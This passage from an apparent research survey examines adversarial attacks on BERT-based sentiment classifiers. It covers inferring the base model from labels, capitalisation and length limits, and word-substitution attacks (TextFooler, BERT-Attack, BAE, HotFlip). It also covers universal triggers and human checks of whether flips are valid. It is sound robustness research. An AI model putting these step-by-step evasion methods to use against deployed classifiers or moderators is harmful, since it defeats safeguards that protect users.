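The main difficulty is building the second input. Chen and colleagues adjusted each image's pixels in 30,000 small steps. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can only swap one for another of BERT's 30,000 vocabulary entries, keep the swap if it brings the two pooled vectors closer, and go on to the next position. The victim's tokeniser must also split the finished string back into the same tokens. The second text doesn't have to make sense, so the attacker has much more freedom than someone writing an adversarial text, but the match will probably be less exact than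 with images.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack on image classifiers. It assumes that the attacker can only query the candidate base models through a paid interface. The attack makes small random changes to an image and uses the model's responses to estimate how to adjust it, which works because an image model's output varies smoothly with small changes. The researchers trained classifiers for three image tasks on frozen features from a fixed set of six candidates, and crafted 50 images per candidate. The attack identified the base model behind most of the targeted services, never identified a wrong one, and cost at most about $100 per candidate. The researchers describe the framework as independent of the task, but they tested it only on image models.

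Their decision rule could also fail when there are only two labels. It selects a candidate only if the candidate's agreement score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates. Suppose the right candidate's pairs agree 100% of the time, and the five wrong candidates' pairs agree 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the time. The right candidate is then only 1.43 standard deviations above the average, so the rule rejects all six.

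High accidental agreement is normal when there are only two labels. If a classifier gives a share $q$ of unfamiliar inputs the same label, two unrelated ones agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is never below one half. At $q = 0.9$ it is 82%. Once $q$ passes about 85%, wrong candidates can be expected to pass the 75% threshold that Chen and colleagues would apply to a two-label task.

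An attacker could exploit this bias. Suppose the victim labels 90% of nonsense texts negative. The attacker can discover this with a few queries, then pair every nonsense text with a positive review. A nonsense text made for the wrong base model would get the same label as its paired review only about 10% of the time.

Each label gives the attacker at most one bit of information, so four labels can distinguish at most $2^4 = 16$ cases, and identifying one of 16 candidate models takes at least four queries. Allowing for "none of these" makes 17 cases and raises the minimum to five. If the attacker also has to work out which of three ways the developer pooled the token vectors, there are 48 cases, or 49 with "none of these", and the minimum is six. Noise raises the minimum further. If each label is misleading one time in five, it provides only 0.28 bits, and 16 candidates need about 15 queries.

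A real attack would need more than four queries, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's output layer and so can't predict which label a text would get under each candidate. Comparing within a pair avoids this problem but takes more queries. The table shows how many pairs per candidate would keep below 5% the chance that a wrong candidate matches on every pair. It assumes that there are 16 candidates sharing the same ordinary reviews, that accidental matches are independent, and that the right candidate always matches.

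| How often a wrong candidate's pair matches | Pairs per candidate | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 51 |
| 50% | 9 | 153 |
| 80% | 26 | 442 |

These totals are feasible on most public services, though well above "a few". The assumption that the right candidate always matches is the most likely to fail, because a token-by-token search is coarse.

Another problem, mostly absent with images, is that a search for a string with the same features as a glowing review may well settle on words like "wonderful" and "superb". Every competent sentiment classifier would label such a string positive, so it would get the same label as the review whatever the base model. The attacker could exclude words with an obvious tone from the search, but that would make it harder to find a string whose features closely match the review's.

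Services that return more than one bit are easier targets. A predicted star rating from one to five carries up to 2.3 bits, and separate verdicts on a film's acting, plot and music carry up to three.

### Capital letters, emoji and the length limit

A text classifier leaks some information that an image classifier doesn't, because every kind of fine-tuning leaves the base model's tokeniser unchanged.

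The simplest clue is whether capital letters change the classifier's output. One release of BERT is "uncased", meaning that its tokeniser first converts all text to lower case, so a classifier built on it must give "GOOD" and "good" exactly the same probability. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, keeps capitals, so a classifier built on it usually gives the two slightly different probabilities. An attacker who can see the scores can submit one review in both forms and compare the probabilities to the last decimal place.

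If a review and its lower-cased copy get different scores, the model isn't uncased, but identical scores may mean either that the model is uncased or that the developer lower-cases every review before it reaches the model. An attacker who sees only labels learns less, because most reviews keep their label whether or not the model can see the capitals. The attacker would have to find a review so close to the decision boundary that changing its case flips the label.

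Emoji and other rare characters can help identify the model in a similar way. BERT's tokeniser replaces a character outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so two reviews that differ only in which unfamiliar emoji they contain become the same input. RoBERTa and GPT-2 build their tokens from bytes and can represent any character, so the two reviews remain different inputs.

The length limit is more useful because an attacker can find it from labels alone. BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens, and many classifiers cut off anything longer. *Matching Pairs* (Foley, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) mentions this limit as a feature that fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa often inherit. An attacker can write a long stretch of bland filler followed by a furious passage. While the passage is within the limit, the label should be negative. Once enough filler is added, the passage is cut off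 and the label goes back to whatever the filler alone would get. By repeatedly halving the range, the attacker can find the cut-off among 1,024 possible positions in ten queries.

The attacker can also use the position of the cut-off to learn how the tokeniser splits words. BERT accepts 512 tokens, including the classification token and the separator, which leaves 510 for the text. If the filler is a repeated word that one tokeniser keeps whole and another splits in two, the cut-off comes after 510 words with the first and 255 with the second. The attacker could repeat the search with different filler words to rule out one vocabulary after another.

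Developers can unintentionally obscure this clue. Some set a shorter limit, such as 128 or 256 tokens, to save computing time. Others split long reviews into pieces and average the results, so nothing is cut off. An attacker could still use the ratio between the cut-offs for two filler words if the limit were shorter, but not if the results were averaged.

| What the attacker sends | What it can separate | What can mislead |
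|---|---|---|
| One review in capitals and in lower case | Uncased from cased models | Developer lower-cases all input |
| Two reviews with different rare emoji | "Unknown" token from byte-based vocabularies | Developer strips emoji |
| Filler followed by a furious passage | Length limits and word-splitting rules | Shorter limit, or splitting into pieces |

All of these clues can identify a family of models but not the exact weights. The uncased versions of BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) share one vocabulary, as do many models made by training BERT further on tweets, financial news or product reviews. Models with the same vocabulary treat "GOOD" and "good" the same way and cut a review off at the same word. If 16 candidates fell into four equal families, perfect tokeniser clues would narrow them to four, and the attacker would need two more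 bits of information to find the right one.

Those last two bits matter because a base-only attack copies internal vectors, and models that share a tokeniser can have completely different vectors for the same review. Only a test of the features can separate such models. These tests have worked on image models. Chen's seven candidates included two versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the same architecture but trained by different organisations, and Chen could tell them apart using the paired inputs. Nobody seems to have tried this with two BERT models.

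### Tests that read what a model writes

Research on tracing language models has mostly dealt with generators. A public contest in 2022 produced the first widely reported scores. In *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge*, Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) describe how contestants had to match each of 12 anonymous fine-tuned models to one of 11 possible base models or to "None". They could send prompts to the anonymous models and read the continuations, and they could use the base models without restriction. Contestants were ranked by the number of correct matches, with ties broken in favour of fewer queries.

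The best of the 13 teams matched seven of the 12 models, using 1,212 queries. Three more teams matched six, one of them with only 168 queries. The organisers' automatic baseline also matched six, but it generated about 500,000 strings.

The top three teams worked by hand, asking about recent events to estimate how recent a model's training data was, writing prompts in Chinese and Indian languages, inserting the special markers that particular models use between texts, and comparing the length and style of the replies. Two contestants noticed that some of the anonymous models took longer to load and inferred that these were the largest. Merkhofer and colleagues warn that these techniques won't scale to longer lists of candidates, especially if the candidates share training data.

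The closest thing to a direct test on sentiment was one of the 12 models, a version of XLNet (a 2019 language model) fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Its published name includes "textattack", the name of a software library for attacking text classifiers, so it probably started out as a sentiment classifier. Nine of the 13 teams matched it correctly, which tied for the best result on any model. They could do so because the contest's interface had the model generate text, and both it and its base model produced distinctively repetitive text. A sentiment service would have returned "positive" or "negative" instead, so the teams would not have had that clue. Only four teams correctly matched a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDB reviews, which produced less peculiar text.

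Foley and colleagues studied the same problem more systematically, using ten base models and one fine-tuned descendant of each. Their best method matched eight of the ten pairs. They trained a separate detector to recognise each base model's replies, first on a large general set of prompts and then on 150 prompts chosen to bring out differences. They then ran the detectors on each fine-tuned model's replies and chose the base model whose detector responded most strongly. Simpler methods did worse. Looking for identical replies to the same prompt matched five models, as did hand-written rules from the contest's winning entry. A method based on how predictable each reply was under the candidate base model matched one.

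The best method also matched an XLNet model, which its developer had fine-tuned on IMDB, to its base model. In a separate experiment, Foley and colleagues fine-tuned two base models themselves on several datasets, including film reviews and Amazon reviews. The similarity between the new data and the original training data affected tracing more than the length of fine-tuning did. A multilingual model became very hard to trace after training on Tajik, a language absent from its original data. English reviews are common on the web, so fine-tuning on them may change the base model less, though this inference is based on two small generators.

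These methods don't transfer directly to a sentiment classifier. The developer usually replaces the base model's word-prediction layer with a two-row matrix, so the classifier produces no text to examine. Its output also carries much less information. One token from a 30,000-word vocabulary can carry nearly 15 bits, and a 20-token reply carries far more than any label. *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, an earlier study (2021), tested whether a few sentences of generated text could reveal which of 108 fine-tuned generators had produced them. The best method included the right generator in its top ten guesses 68.9% of the time.

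A few of the contestants' ideas might still work when the attacker sees only labels. A classifier built on a multilingual model can often judge a Finnish review even if the developer fine-tuned it only on English ones, whereas one built on an English-only model would be close to guessing. Twenty Finnish reviews would probably be enough to tell the two apart, but this test, too, identifies only the family of the underlying model.

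### Provenance tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods have started to use narrower answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to two models and compares the outputs. Because unrelated models also agree some of the time, it tests whether the suspect agrees with the supposed base model more often than a model with a different origin would be expected to, rather than using a fixed threshold.

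That comparison is essential for sentiment, where even unrelated classifiers agree on most reviews. Two classifiers that are each 94% accurate must agree on at least 88% of reviews, because each is wrong on only 6%. An attacker who sees only the labels for ordinary reviews therefore learns very little about the base model.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) comes closest to label-only access. Its method gives a language model multiple-choice questions and records only which option it picks. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with a fine-tuned version of itself on 32 and with an unrelated model on 21. The gap became much larger when the researchers kept only questions on which the original model was confident, gave the same answer however the options were ordered, and made a mistake that an unrelated model seldom made. On 40 such questions, the related model agreed on 39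 and the unrelated one on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related. So a model's choices among a few fixed options can reveal where it came from, if the investigator picks the right inputs.

However, the models in that study could answer the questions before and after fine-tuning, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers directly. A base model such as BERT doesn't output a sentiment label until someone adds an output layer. The older methods for classifiers that Zhang and colleagues review also compare one finished classifier with another. One of these methods, IPGuard, tests inputs close to a classifier's decision boundary.

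An attacker could try to identify the base model by training a few sentiment classifiers on each candidate, each with different reviews. They would then look for reviews that nearly all the classifiers built on one base model get wrong and nearly all the others get right. If the victim makes the same mistakes, that suggests it uses the same base model. This method needs only labels and natural text, so it is more practical than crafting strings token by token. It works only if a classifier's mistakes come mainly from its base model rather than its training reviews. That is far from certain, especially since Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, could often tell from a fine-tuned model's outputs what kind of data its developer had used.

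In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) query text classifiers that return only a label, including sentiment classifiers. To work out what each label of an undocumented classifier means, they generate sentences on many subjects, keep those that receive a given label, and then vary them to map the region of meaning that the label covers. On average, about 92% of the sentences in these regions received the expected label. A sentiment attacker would have the same access, but the method reveals what task the classifier was built for, which the attacker already knows, and doesn't identify the base model.

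### Guessing the most popular base model

An attacker could also guess the base model without running any test. If a share $s$ of sentiment classifiers are built on the most popular base model, guessing that model succeeds with probability $s$ and requires no queries. A test is therefore worth running only if its success rate is higher than $s$.

Guessing would probably work better in practice than published accuracy scores suggest. In the 2022 contest, GPT-2 was the base of two of the 12 models, so answering "GPT-2" every time would have been right twice. Three of the 13 teams did no better than that. In the experiment by Foley and colleagues, a constant guess would have been right once out of ten, the same as their weakest method. But the models in both pools were deliberately varied, and developers don't choose base models that evenly.

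We don't know how unevenly developers choose among models. In May 2023, Foley and colleagues counted more than 209,000 models on Hugging Face, the repository from which many developers download them. The site publishes download figures, but these don't show what developers built with the models, and automated software tests download the same few models repeatedly. We therefore can't say whether $s$ for sentiment classifiers is closer to 10% or 60%.

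The attacker should also consider how popular each base model is when interpreting a test. Suppose 40% of classifiers are built on one base model and 4% on another with the same tokeniser. Before any test, the first model is ten times as likely as the second. If a set of paired texts then gives a result that is three times as likely under the second model, the first is still more than three times as likely overall. The result would have to be more than ten times as likely under the second model to make it the better guess.

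The sensible strategy that takes the least effort is probably to combine the two approaches. A few dozen queries testing capitals, emoji and length could narrow the candidates to one tokeniser family, and the attacker could then guess the most popular model in it. To check the guess, the attacker could use that model to make a few adversarial texts and send them to the victim classifier. If the texts flip the label, it hardly matters exactly which base model the classifier uses, but if they don't, the attacker can't tell whether the guess was wrong or the attack doesn't work on text.

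## How is a positive text altered so that a classifier reads it as negative?

Most published attacks on sentiment classifiers assume more access than our threat model allows. The attacker either has the victim classifier's weights or can submit any number of texts and see its output probabilities. We still start with these attacks because an attacker who has only the base model would have to adapt the same techniques.

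Attacks are easiest to compare by flip rate, the share of correctly classified positive reviews that the classifier labels negative after the alteration. Most papers combine positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive attacks in their success rates, so these only approximate the flip rate.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees the victim's probabilities but not its weights. The attack first looks for the words that matter most. It deletes each word $w$ from the review $X$ in turn and measures how far the positive probability falls:

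$$I_w = p_{\text{pos}}(X) - p_{\text{pos}}(X \setminus w).$$

TextFooler scores each word by how much the positive probability falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion flips the label to negative, TextFooler also adds the rise in the negative probability. With only two labels, the rise equals the fall, so the word's score doubles.

Here is how the ranking might look for "A warm, funny and quietly moving film", which the classifier rates 95% positive. The probabilities are invented.

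| Word deleted | Positive probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| funny | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| warm | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| quietly | 0.94 | 0.01 |

TextFooler never replaces "a" and "and", because changing such common function words tends to break the grammar. It starts with "moving" and works down the list:

1. Collect up to 50 candidate synonyms. These are the words whose vectors are most similar to the vector for "moving", with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The vectors come from a collection designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
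2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech. "Relocation" is a noun, so it goes.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the review, and use a sentence encoder (a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector) to compare the result with the original. Discard candidates that change the sentence too much.
4. Send the surviving versions to the victim. If any of them flips the label, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the positive probability most, and go on to the next word.

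Suppose "stirring" lowers the probability to 0.74, and replacing "funny" with "comical" then lowers it to 0.46. The classifier now labels "A warm, comical and quietly stirring film" negative, although most readers would still read it as praise.

With label-only access, the attacker would see "positive" after every deletion in the table and couldn't rank the words.

Jin and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. MR contains single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, and Yelp contains reviews of local businesses. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label the attack flipped.

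| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |

Most of this success comes from choosing the right words to replace. When the researchers replaced the same share of words in MR sentences but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity check strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. Older classifiers without a pre-trained language model were even easier to fool, and on IMDB their accuracy fell to 0.3% or less.

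### Letting a language model suggest the words

A synonym list gives the same replacements for a word whatever the sentence. "Poor" and "broke" are synonyms when they describe a person, but "the restaurant service was broke" makes no sense. BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words in a text, so it can suggest replacements that fit the context.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the original BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from it. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a blank instead of deleting it. It then runs the whole review through BERT once, with every word visible, and takes the model's top predictions at each position as candidate replacements. The words stay visible because BERT's prediction for a hidden word would depend only on the context, and so need not be a synonym. If "cat" is hidden in "I like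 the cat", "dog" fits just as well.

BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from its candidate replacements. On Yelp, it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per review. In the same comparison, TextFooler changed 12.8% of the words and needed 743 queries. On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries.

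Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hide the word to be replaced before using BERT to suggest substitutes. They point out that BERT may then turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad", which is grammatical but reverses the meaning. To prevent this, they keep only substitutes that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence at least 80% similar to the original, according to a sentence encoder.

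BAE can also insert words. The BERT classifier correctly labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive. After BAE inserted two positive words and changed "film" to "movie", the classifier labelled the result, "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", as negative.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers after each version of the attack.

| Attack | IMDB | MR |
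|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replacing words | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| BAE, inserting words | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replacing or inserting at each position | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting | 16.0% | 19.2% |

TextFooler left MR accuracy at 30.7% here, compared with 11.5% in Jin's experiment. Each team trained its own classifiers, and differences in how strictly they filtered the substitutes may also have contributed to the gap.

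Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that an attacker who takes replacement words from the victim's base model may be at a disadvantage. Their replacement attack, which takes its words from BERT, was weaker than TextFooler against BERT classifiers on all four sentiment datasets, but stronger in seven of eight comparisons on classifiers not built from BERT. They think BERT's suggestions may not change a BERT classifier's internal representations much, because the two models started from the same weights. If so, knowing the base model would not help an attacker who uses it only as a source of synonyms. But BERT-Attack also takes its words from BERT and did better than TextFooler against BERT classifiers, so how an attack filters the suggestions may matter more than the shared weights.

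### Choosing a word from the gradient

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can use the gradient to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary at once, instead of trying candidates one at a time.

Let $L$ be the classifier's loss for the label "negative", which falls as the negative probability rises. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. For small changes,

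$$L(e') \approx L(e_i) + (e' - e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L,$$

so the attacker picks the replacement

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}}\ (e' - e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L,$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all token embeddings. For example, take embeddings with two numbers instead of 768. If the current embedding is $(1, 1)$ and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, a token at $(0, 1)$ should lower the loss by 2, while one at $(2, 2)$ should raise it by 1. The attacker would choose $(0, 1)$.

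This calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, plus one dot product for each token in the vocabulary. It is only an approximation, because replacing one word's embedding with another's is not a small change. Attackers therefore usually run the most promising candidates through the classifier to see which works best.

HotFlip, a method from 2017, chooses replacements this way. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested it on a classifier of Rotten Tomatoes sentences that used a recurrent network, an older design than BERT. Changing one word per sentence with HotFlip lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, while changing one word with TextFooler lowered it to 49.9%. HotFlip was also about eight times faster. But it picks whichever word raises the classifier's error most, whether or not that word is a synonym, so some of its successful attacks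 probably changed the sentence's actual sentiment.

Other gradient methods copy image attacks more directly. They shift a word's embedding in a direction that increases the classifier's error, then replace the word with the real word whose embedding is nearest. Xu and colleagues found that these methods mostly produced "word salad". Researchers still use gradients to attack BERT, and *Breaking BERT* (2025) uses them against tweet classifiers.

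### One trigger for every review

The attacks described so far start over with each review. A trigger, by contrast, is a short word sequence that changes a classifier's label on many different texts when added to them. Once an attacker has found one, anyone can paste it in front of a review without querying the classifier again.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search for the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss over a collection of positive reviews:

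$$\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\text{negative},\, f(t;x))\right],$$

where $f(t;x)$ is the classifier's output for review $x$ with the trigger in front. The search begins with "the the the". It averages the gradient over a batch of reviews, uses the first-order formula to list the best replacements for each of the three words, keeps the combinations that work best on the batch, and repeats.

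The researchers banned the words in a sentiment lexicon so that the search wouldn't simply find insults. The search then produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive SST-2 sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, a flip rate of about 66%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. For negative sentences, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

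The first classifier was a recurrent network that used older word vectors. The second used ELMo, an early pre-trained language model whose vectors depend on context. One trigger, a meaningless string of four characters, lowered the second classifier's accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%. Neither classifier was a fine-tuned transformer, so we can't tell from these figures how well triggers work on BERT. Wallace and colleagues also had access to the weights of both classifiers, and the figures don't measure how well a trigger works on a classifier it was not made for.

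A nonsense trigger doesn't change the review's own words, so a reader would probably still recognise the praise but be puzzled by the first three words. Later work has tried to make triggers read like ordinary phrases by searching only among word sequences that a text generator would produce. This restriction means that the best natural trigger can't be stronger than the best unrestricted trigger of the same length. Natural phrases also carry meaning, so an ordinary-sounding complaint would lower the score by changing what the review says.

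### When the reader's opinion changes too

The main objection to text attacks is that many of the changed labels may be correct because the edit also changed the text's sentiment, as when an attacker replaces "superb" with "poor". Requiring each replacement to be a synonym with the same part of speech may not prevent this. In the running example, "laughable" is close in meaning to "funny" and is also an adjective, but "A warm, laughable and quietly stirring film" is no longer clearly praise.

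Xu and colleagues argue that a good adversarial text must meet four criteria: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads naturally, and would still get the original label from a human reader. The last criterion matters for text because an attack could otherwise replace "amazing" with "awful". It hardly matters for images, where small changes almost never alter what people see.

They consider the last criterion a matter for human judgement, and automatic checks can fail on the others too. A BERT model they tried, which was trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, rated word salad as very acceptable. They therefore asked crowdworkers about the output of three attacks, using 25 positive-to-negative and 25 negative-to-positive texts for each attack at each of two strengths. The workers judged whether each text was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded, and whether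 it was positive or negative. The researchers concluded that all three attacks sacrificed some of the original sentiment to fool the classifier. However, the pattern was not entirely consistent, as the workers agreed with the original label more often when the HotFlip and TextFooler attacks were stronger.

### How much success survives human checking

A flip is valid if human readers still give the altered text its original label, which here is positive. If an attack has flip rate $F$ and a share $v$ of its flips are valid, it turns a share

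$$F \times v$$

of the positive reviews into genuine errors.

In Jin and colleagues' own human check, two judges per task labelled original and altered MR sentences, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. But the check covered only 100 altered sentences, which the researchers had made to fool a recurrent network, not BERT.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 that the researchers required. One attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

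Researchers tightened TextFooler's filters until people generally agreed that its changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. With these filters, the attack succeeded far less often on BERT.

| Dataset | Success with original filters | Success with strict filters | Strict, but without the word-similarity filter |
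|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

The strict results in this table are a cautious estimate of how often an attack can succeed, because they count only attacks that use near-exact synonyms. The share of TextFooler's flips on MR that are valid may be higher than the table's figure of about one in eight. The strict filters preserve the whole meaning of a text, which is more than a valid flip requires. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is strange and means something different, but a reader might still take it as praise. The strict word filter also rejects many acceptable synonyms. When the researchers removed only that filter, success on IMDB rose to 87.1%.

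Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of altered texts. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, using texts of at most 50 words. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered texts mixed with the unaltered originals of five other texts. Participants gave altered texts the original label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for unaltered texts. Readers therefore disagreed with the original label about one time in nine even when the text was unaltered.

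Readers agreed with the original label for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, close to the rate for unaltered ones. The rate was 71.1% for BERT-Attack, although it changes fewer words than TextFooler, and 55.4% for BAE, barely above chance. A single badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, and across all the attacks, the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the original label.

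*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could do better than the algorithms. The researchers recruited 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa-based classifier that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB. Each worker received four reviews and could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and was told to preserve the meaning and grammar. An interface highlighted the most influential words and showed how each change affected the classifier's confidence. The workers produced 170 usable attempts, and the researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews.

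A separate group then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text. An average rating above 3 counted as positive and one below 3 as negative. The human attackers flipped the classifier's label on 48.8% of the reviews, but only 58% of those reviews kept their original sentiment. TextFooler flipped the label on 99.4%, and 93% of those kept their original sentiment.

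The table compares the two studies and also includes a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising word swaps, and a particle swarm attack, which searches through many combinations at once. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of valid flips on the IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Original label kept, short texts (Dyrmishi) | Valid share of flips, IMDB (Mozes) | Success rate, IMDB (Mozes) | Valid flips as a share of reviews, IMDB |
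|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% | 99.4% | 92% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% | 43.0% | 35% |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 86% | 38.2% | 33% |
| Human attackers | not tested | 58% | 48.8% | 28% |

The IMDB figures somewhat favor the attacker. Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, so an attack that turned clear praise into a neutral review would not count against the attacker.

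Text length probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. One IMDB review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had ever seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". That clause now expresses praise on its own, but raters still gave the review the lowest possible score, presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. A long review can keep its overall sentiment after a substitution that would reverse the meaning of a single sentence, so replacing "superb" with "poor" could be a valid flip in a 300-word review but not in a seven-word sentence.

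Most of TextFooler's reported successes still count if readers only have to agree about the sentiment. On short texts, multiplying Jin's 86.6% success rate on MR by Dyrmishi's 85.9% gives about 74%, a rough estimate because the two studies used different classifiers and samples. Far fewer successes count if the whole meaning must stay the same, as Morris and colleagues found with strict filters. These rates combine positive and negative reviews, so the rate of valid flips for positive reviews alone could be higher or lower.

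TextFooler's attack succeeds much less often if its texts also have to get past a moderator as ordinary reviews. Participants in Dyrmishi's study thought that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered ones. If 85.9% of the texts keep their sentiment and 38.5% don't look suspicious, between 24.4% and 38.5% do both.

### Rewriting the review, and newer classifiers

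Word substitution may be too restrictive. Mozes and colleagues suggest letting attackers change whole phrases, and Morris and colleagues expected better paraphrasing models to enable attacks that go beyond synonyms.

An attacker can now use a large language model to rewrite a review. The attacker asks the model for 20 versions that keep the review's opinion, runs the classifier on them, and picks the one with the lowest positive probability. The model then rewrites that version, and the process repeats until the classifier labels a version negative. Unlike TextFooler, this attack can reorder a sentence or use an idiom. "A warm, funny and quietly moving film" might become "I laughed, and then I had to pretend there was something in my eye." The new sentence has no obvious word of praise, but people would still read it as a recommendation.

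Rewriting a positive text can still make it less positive to human readers, which would make the attack invalid. The easiest way to lower the classifier's positive score is to weaken the praise, so repeatedly selecting the lowest-scoring version may gradually turn a rave into a lukewarm review. Asking a language model to check the sentiment would be easy, but it could miss shifts in tone that it introduced, so human readers would still need to judge the final texts.

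The preparatory tasks in Mozes and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how much freedom helps an attacker fool the classifier. Crowdworkers succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote a deceptive review from scratch and 86% when they could swap any words they liked, but only 48.8% when they also had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The researchers don't report how often readers accepted the sentiment of the freely written reviews. A skilled writer may also need few queries. The human attackers' valid flips took 10.9 queries on average, not counting those that produced the highlighting, whereas TextFooler's took 515. None of the human studies described here tested rewriting by a large language model, so they don't provide a valid-flip rate for it.

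Newer fine-tuned models are not obviously safer. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, yet TextFooler flipped its predictions on 169 of the 170 reviews in Mozes and colleagues' experiment.

A prompted large language model would be harder to attack with these methods, though it might still mislabel altered reviews. If its weights are private and it returns only a label, the attacker can't compute gradients or rank words by how much deleting each one changes the model's confidence. The queries would also cost more. At Valdes Gonzalez's estimated running costs, the 1,134 queries TextFooler needs for an average IMDB review would cost between one and four cents with a fine-tuned model and at least 96 cents with a prompted one.

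## Can the pre-trained model alone supply texts that fool the classifier?

TextFooler and similar attacks need the victim classifier's probabilities at every step, so an attacker who has only the base model can't run them. But they can compute the base model's vector for any text as often as they like, without the victim's owner noticing. Wang and colleagues used only this kind of access to fool image classifiers whose features were frozen.

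The evidence for text is more limited. Using only a pre-trained language model, researchers have found triggers that change the labels assigned by prompt-tuned sentiment classifiers. In the one direct test on conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, such triggers did barely better than random words.

### Matching a negative review's vector

The image attack translates into text almost symbol for symbol. Let $c(x)$ be the base model's pooled vector for a text $x$, and let $E(x)$ be the set of edited versions of a positive review that people would still read as positive. The attacker picks a negative review $x_t$ and solves

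$$\min_{x' \in E(x)}\ \lVert c(x') - c(x_t)\rVert_2 .$$

The attacker would list acceptable substitutes for each word, run the edited versions through the base model, and keep the one whose vector is closest to the negative review's. If a short review has five replaceable words with five substitutes each, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ versions, few enough to try them all. A long review with 100 replaceable words has about $10^{78}$ versions, so the attacker would have to change one word at a time and keep whichever change helps most.

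If the developer froze the base model and the attacker knows how the developer pooled the token vectors, the margin argument from the image attack applies unchanged. The classifier must then give the negative label to any edited text whose vector is close enough to the negative review's.

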